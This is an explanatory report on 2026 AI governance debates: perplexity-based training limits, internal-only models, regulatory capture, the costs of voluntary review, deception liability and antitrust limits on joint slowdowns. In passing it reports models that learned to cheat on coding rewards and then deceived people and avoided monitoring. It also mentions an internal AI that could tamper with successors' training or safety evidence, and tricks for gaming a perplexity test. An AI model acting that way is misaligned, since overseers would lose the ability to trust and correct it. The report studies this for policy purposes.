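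In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for loss on its own test on 22 November and proposed using the measure for shared safety standards. The test uses internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By the time the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2).

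Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

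Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. It has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also gives a number, which leaves less room for argument than a company's written case that its model is safe.

### Whom each measure would constrain

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The clearest is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

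Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how much that can matter. He used an index of overall ability that Anthropic calculates internally. Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) gives the figures in the first three columns below. The two limits are invented to show how the choice of measure changes the outcome.

| Model | Loss | Ability index | If loss may not fall below 0.89 | If the index may not exceed 145 |
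|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |

The limit on loss would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 is the more capable model. A limit on the index would do the reverse. A company that is good at pretraining would therefore prefer a limit on the index, and one that is good at reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on loss.

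Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained with rewards can learn to earn them by cheating. In 2025, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model then seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, while the first seems far from it.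 Each company also measures loss on its own private code. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve much of this, but someone would have to choose the text and keep it out of every company's training data.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a trusted third party could create a perplexity test fairly easily, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look incapable. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

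Larsen and colleagues also describe an "overhang". If companies stop at the limit for a year but keep discovering better training methods, they can use all of those discoveries as soon as the limit rises or a company breaks it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a temporary delay is worthwhile and companies could improve the standard later. But they want an independent adjudicator, and they would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited the build-up of unused methods.

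It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best models would gain 10 points in a year without a limit, they might gain about 5 with one. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into reinforcement learning.

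The exchange has already been useful because both companies disclosed figures they had kept private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI and adding that Anthropic had shared less. Twelve days after OpenAI published its figures, Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". A disclosure that helps competitors is better evidence that a company wants a deal than a general call for cooperation.

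It is harder to say which company would gain from which measure. The companies' loss figures are not comparable, so outsiders cannot tell which company is closer to 0.68. OpenAI proposed a number it has tracked since at least 2019, and Kaplan argued partly from an index that Anthropic calculates. Each company would take a risk by accepting a limit its rival understood better. Kaplan's reply also calls for outside checks, including evaluators working inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. Governments had no formal part in the exchange.

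### Models that never leave the company

One advantage of a limit on training over most existing arrangements is that it would apply to models a developer never releases. Executive Order 14409, for example, ties the government's early access to the date a model goes to trusted partners, and that date may never come if a company keeps the model for its own staff.

A model can be dangerous even if its developer only uses it internally. Anthropic's policy describes the possibility that an AI system working inside a developer could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Someone could also steal a powerful unreleased model. Strict rules that apply only to release might make the problem worse, because a company could keep its strongest model internal and use it to build the next one.

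Anthropic covers some internal models in its risk reports, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company made that determination on 20 March, the analysis would be due on 19 April, 49 days after use began. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses a system called only "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5, so outsiders may learn little about a model beyond its existence.

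Outside evaluators have begun to examine how AI companies use their own models internally, but only with the companies' agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. California goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives officials the companies' conclusions but not access to the models.

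### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards the interests of the firms they are meant to govern. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how it might happen in the United States. The experts worried most about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The study did not measure how often capture has changed a rule.

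Later events fit parts of this account. Companies helped remove New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and three developers edited the secret US review framework. A company can also support safety measures in public while its executives work against regulation. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas, including auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to the industry-friendly lobbying that OpenAI executives lead through a political committee, Leading the Future.

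The best argument for involving developers is that officials cannot write workable tests without them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It changes its most accurate tests so often that it stopped asking its board to approve them in advance. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, they would probably be obsolete within a year. Officials who refused to talk to developers might also miss a danger that only the people training the model had noticed.

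Developers' expertise justifies giving them a large role in designing tests, but a much smaller one in setting thresholds. Suppose everyone agrees that a model would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. A developer's expertise helps to produce that estimate, but it is not enough to decide whether the public should accept the extra risk in return for the model's benefits. The developer also earns money if the answer is yes.

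How much more developers know than outsiders also depends partly on who has access to which information. METR could question Anthropic's judgement after seeing private data, and American nuclear officials gave Anthropic warning signs that its engineers could not have obtained alone. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends more transparency and closer oversight of technical bottlenecks as developers find ways to improve models beyond pretraining.

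Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. Until third parties do this, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the arguments for the company's own models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the company relies on comparisons with its rivals' risks.

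## What do firms gain and lose by taking part?

Developers that take part in voluntary arrangements have gained expert testing and some influence over the rules, but they have lost time and some control over their releases. The most valuable gain would be protection from harsher government action, but the evidence that taking part provides it is mixed. Lawyers and lobbyists also describe several gains and losses that, as far as the public record shows, have not yet happened.

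| Gain or loss | What has happened | What people have only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing and classified knowledge | Government testers found flaws, and nuclear officials supplied warning signs | Companies that join will get help from federal cyber defenders sooner |
| Influence on the terms | Three developers edited the US framework, and Meta's chief executive drafted the September accord | The edits weakened the framework |
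| Public trust | No clear evidence | Customers will prefer models that the government has reviewed |
| Government contracts | OpenAI won Pentagon work, but not because of safety testing | Companies that stay out will lose contracts |
| Protection from harsher action | OpenAI accepted a request and did not receive an order | Its cooperation is the reason |
| Advantage over weaker rivals | No clear evidence | The cost of a review will keep start-ups out |
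| Delay | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | Future reviews will overrun |
| Exposure of trade secrets | No publicly known leak | Government copies and records could reveal them |
| Restricted access for staff | A reported term whose meaning is unclear | Developers' own work will slow down |
| Dependence on official goodwill | Anthropic made promises about future models while an order was in force | Officials will demand political concessions |
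| Legal risk | Subscribers sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down | Courts will treat broken pledges as deception |

### Gains

The government doesn't charge companies for the testing, but they supply special versions of their models and a good deal of staff time. In return, they have learned about flaws they had missed, and Anthropic received warning signs to look for, drawn from secret knowledge of nuclear weapons.

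Executive Order 14409 may add another benefit by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate searches for software flaws and distribute repairs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide for the law firm Skadden, that companies that decline the order's review may be at a disadvantage in getting federal cybersecurity resources, government contracts and trusted-partner status. Their warning is a prediction based on the order's text, which contains no penalty for declining.

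The best evidence on contracts comes from a dispute about military use. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon's standoff with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to sell the Pentagon and other agencies access to its models through Amazon's cloud, for both classified and unclassified work. Officials evidently buy from companies whose terms they like, but that doesn't show that submitting a model for safety testing wins contracts. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also led to protests, resignations and mass uninstallations, so a company can lose some public goodwill by agreeing to terms that officials like.

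A general record of cooperation has not protected companies much from the June export controls or from possible formal cases in Europe. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the September accord and Meta refused the EU code, and none of them is publicly known to have been punished for it. Agreeing to a specific request when officials are worried about a specific model may help more. It seems to have helped OpenAI in June, but that is only one case.

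### Losses

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors about its dependence on the government. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists the president's order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export controls. Anthropic said that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the order and the designation, and that measures like the export controls could return. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic lost much money, but better evidence that the company doesn't think its June settlement ended the danger.

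A month before the shutdown, Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, predicted that officials who could delay a release would use that power to extract concessions. Anthropic's promises about models it had not yet built fit the prediction. Loesel worries more that a future administration will ask developers why their models disagree with federal policy. China's algorithm registration began as a light requirement and became a licensing system in which regulators judge a model's ideology. There is no public evidence that American reviewers have made such demands.

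Losing access to an unreleased model could hurt a developer more than a delay in selling it. It is still unclear whether the reported limit on employees' access during the US review applies to the developer's own staff. If it does, it would slow research as well as delay revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's public filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company with that plan would not want its staff to lose access to its newest model for a month.

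The risk to trade secrets is harder to judge because a leak might stay secret. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the protections closely before they join the review, but companies left out of the August meeting cannot easily do that.

### What a delay costs

A company can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of the harsher action it hopes to avoid. Suppose that each day of delay costs $5 million and that a forced withdrawal would cost $800 million. A 30-day review then costs $150 million, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than 18.75 percentage points (150/800).

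If the review cuts that chance from 30% to 10%, for example, it saves the company an expected $160 million and is just worth the wait. If it cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, it saves an expected $120 million, which is too little to justify the wait. On these figures, a company that puts the chance at 15% before the review should refuse the review, even if it would remove the risk completely.

The figures in the table below are assumptions, except for the three review lengths, which come from the bargaining over the executive order.

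| Case | Days added | Cost per day | Total cost | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day review | 14 | $5 million | $70 million | 8.75 points |
| 30-day review | 30 | $5 million | $150 million | 18.75 points |
| 90-day review | 90 | $5 million | $450 million | 56.25 points |
| 30-day review, and rivals also wait | 30 | $2 million | $60 million | 7.5 points |
| 30-day review, 20 days of it alongside the company's own testing | 10 | $5 million | $50 million | 6.25 points |
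| 30-day review, with both | 10 | $2 million | $20 million | 2.5 points |

The fourth row assumes that $3 million of the daily cost comes from losing customers to a rival with a newer model. If every rival also has to wait, the company keeps those customers, and a much smaller threat is enough to make the review worthwhile.

The fifth row assumes that the company would have spent 20 days on its own final tests anyway. If officials test the same version at the same time, the review adds only 10 days. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had planned its own testing for the weeks of the limited preview. Under the reported August terms, though, developers should submit models that are almost ready for release, when they have less of their own testing left.

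The example's figures are small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day, so a loss of $5 million a day would be less than 3% of revenue. But the break-even point for a 30-day review depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a day's delay cost $50 million and a withdrawal cost $8 billion, the review would still have to lower the risk of withdrawal by 18.75 percentage points.

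The calculation also leaves out the value of finding flaws, which would make the review more attractive to the company, and any harm the model might do to people who are not customers. A company may never have to pay for that harm, so a review could benefit the public even if it is a bad deal for the company.

### When a broken pledge could be deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US federal law against deceptive business practices. It generally treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has applied this test to companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, including promises that no law required. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it.

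A safety pledge could lead to a similar case. Suppose a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then sells one that no outsider has tested. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital choosing between models might have relied on it. It would be much harder to base a case on a promise to "work toward" sharing information, because it gives customers little to rely on.

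A company that changes its mind about a promise hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The case for deception would be stronger if the company never intended to keep the promise or continued to advertise it after dropping it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", which helps explain why it can revise the policy, but calling it voluntary would not excuse a false statement about what the company does.

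Statements about compliance can therefore create more legal risk than the original pledge. For example, on a public page updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. An investigator could check the claim that it is "meeting" them.

Customers cannot sue under the federal law themselves, although many state consumer laws allow them to. Investors in a listed company could also sue if a false statement about safety misled them. There is no known ruling against a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge to a government, so this liability remains theoretical.

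Companies that make no pledges avoid this risk, but courts may still judge them by what other companies do. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect of a reasonable company. If five developers submit their models for review and a sixth does not, someone harmed by the sixth company's model could argue that the company was careless.

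Taking part also creates records that could be used against a company in court. The firm notes that lawyers could subpoena information about flaws that companies share through the new clearinghouse. A company that learned of a flaw before releasing a model and didn't fix it would have trouble claiming that it did not know.

### When joint restraint could break competition law

A developer loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too, so developers have a reason to agree on a delay among themselves. Such an agreement may violate US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

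Cooperation on testing is fairly safe under these rules, because two companies that share a test for bioweapons knowledge can still compete on everything else. Cooperation on release dates or the pace of development is much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to limit output. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar distinction in comments to the antitrust agencies (a16z, 2026). It wants explicit protection for joint evaluations and for sharing information about misuse, but thinks exchanges about future innovation plans should remain "highly suspect".

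Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often give their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not working together more. The government added to the legal uncertainty in late 2024, when it withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint safety work. Antitrust may also be a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to share, and anonymous remarks aren't enough to show whether the worry is sincere.

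Dario Amodei raised the antitrust problem in his essay of 12 September 2026 on slowing AI development. He wanted the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They could both be right, because a company needs no waiver to strengthen its own safeguards but might need one to discuss with a rival how fast either should train its next model.

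Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They hope to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this reduces what a subscription is worth. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

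These facts do not look like strong evidence of an illegal agreement. Executives can support the same idea in public without committing their companies to anything, and the July statement asked for government support for a global effort. The plaintiffs would have a better case if the companies had exchanged private messages about which models to delay. The plaintiffs object to private agreement between companies, but they accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or seek an exemption.

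Even if the suit fails, it could affect bargaining, because a cautious lawyer may advise an executive not to reply to the next essay. Despite the suit, OpenAI's leaders proposed in November that developers adopt common limits on their models' abilities. If rivals agreed to such a limit without a government rule, their agreement would raise the same legal question, and the evidence would be much stronger.

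The administration responded critically to Amodei's request. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion. He said such companies want barriers to entry that protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes a bid for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for conversations.

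Some senators were more receptive. Earlier in the year, they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law, and another wanted regulation in advance instead of cooperation between companies. The experts' arguments are useful, but the Chamber is a business lobby and published only a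 selection of unnamed experts' comments, so they can't be used to measure how common each view is.

One expert gave the most worrying answer for developers, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe, and the court rejected that defence. By the same reasoning, a court might refuse to consider whether slower AI development would make the public safer, because safety is not a benefit to competition. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

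Other proposals would help some companies more than others. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to restore a general safe harbour for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of a market. That could cover several start-ups, but probably not OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. In the Law360 article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

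The safest way for a developer to make its rivals wait is to persuade the government to require the delay. A review that each company arranges separately with officials also involves no agreement between competitors. Large developers therefore have a reason to want government involvement even when they dislike the terms, and critics can reasonably ask which companies the resulting rules would keep out.

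### Leading closed developers

The companies that sell access to the most advanced models without releasing the weights have the most to gain from taking part, because they can afford the work and officials invite them to shape it. Their leaders have also called for more testing and rules. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that he expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A week later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

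Such requests may be sincere and still benefit the companies making them. Suppose preparing for a review costs $10 million for secure storage, lawyers and staff with security clearances. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be a fifth of a year's revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million annually.

These companies also have the most to lose if an arrangement binds only them. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will bring in outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

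### Small firms

Few small firms train models advanced enough for the US review to cover, which weakens the argument that the review keeps such firms out of the market. Legislators can also exempt them, as California did with the revenue threshold in SB 53. No start-up is publicly known to have abandoned a frontier model because of a review.

The effect on small firms as customers is better documented. Every business outside the limited preview of GPT-5.6 had to wait for the model. A start-up selling a tool that finds software flaws could lose contracts while it waited to a competitor that already had access. Ropes & Gray warns that selecting trusted partners could create a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the best models first. Large companies are more likely to be selected because officials want early access to be used to protect critical infrastructure, although the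 order also mentions rural hospitals and community banks.

### Open-weight developers

The US review reportedly excludes open-weight models so far, so their developers avoid the 30-day wait. This could help them catch up with the leading closed companies. The exclusion also makes the review a greater competitive disadvantage for closed developers.

But Nolan reports that some people in the industry think the exclusion could hurt open-weight developers by pushing customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights are also unsure whether they could submit a model. Both effects are predictions, and they would work against each other. A bank that must satisfy its regulator may care a lot about government review, while a programmer who wants a free model probably won't.

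Excluding open-weight models makes less sense for safety. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving Fable 5 because the model ran on machines the company controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more. Nolan also notes that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

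### Firms outside the United States

A foreign developer that joins the US review would have to give an unreleased model to a government whose intelligence agencies help run the process. Ropes & Gray expects this to raise concerns in the developer's home country about security and control of data, and thinks it could help separate the American AI industry from those of other countries. A French company that wants defence contracts in Paris, for example, might lose more than it gains by letting the NSA examine its next model. No foreign developer has publicly reported making this choice.

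American officials can test a foreign model without its developer's agreement if anyone can download it, as they have done with several Chinese models. When officials find a weakness, the developers get the bad publicity but not the early warning that companies with testing agreements receive.
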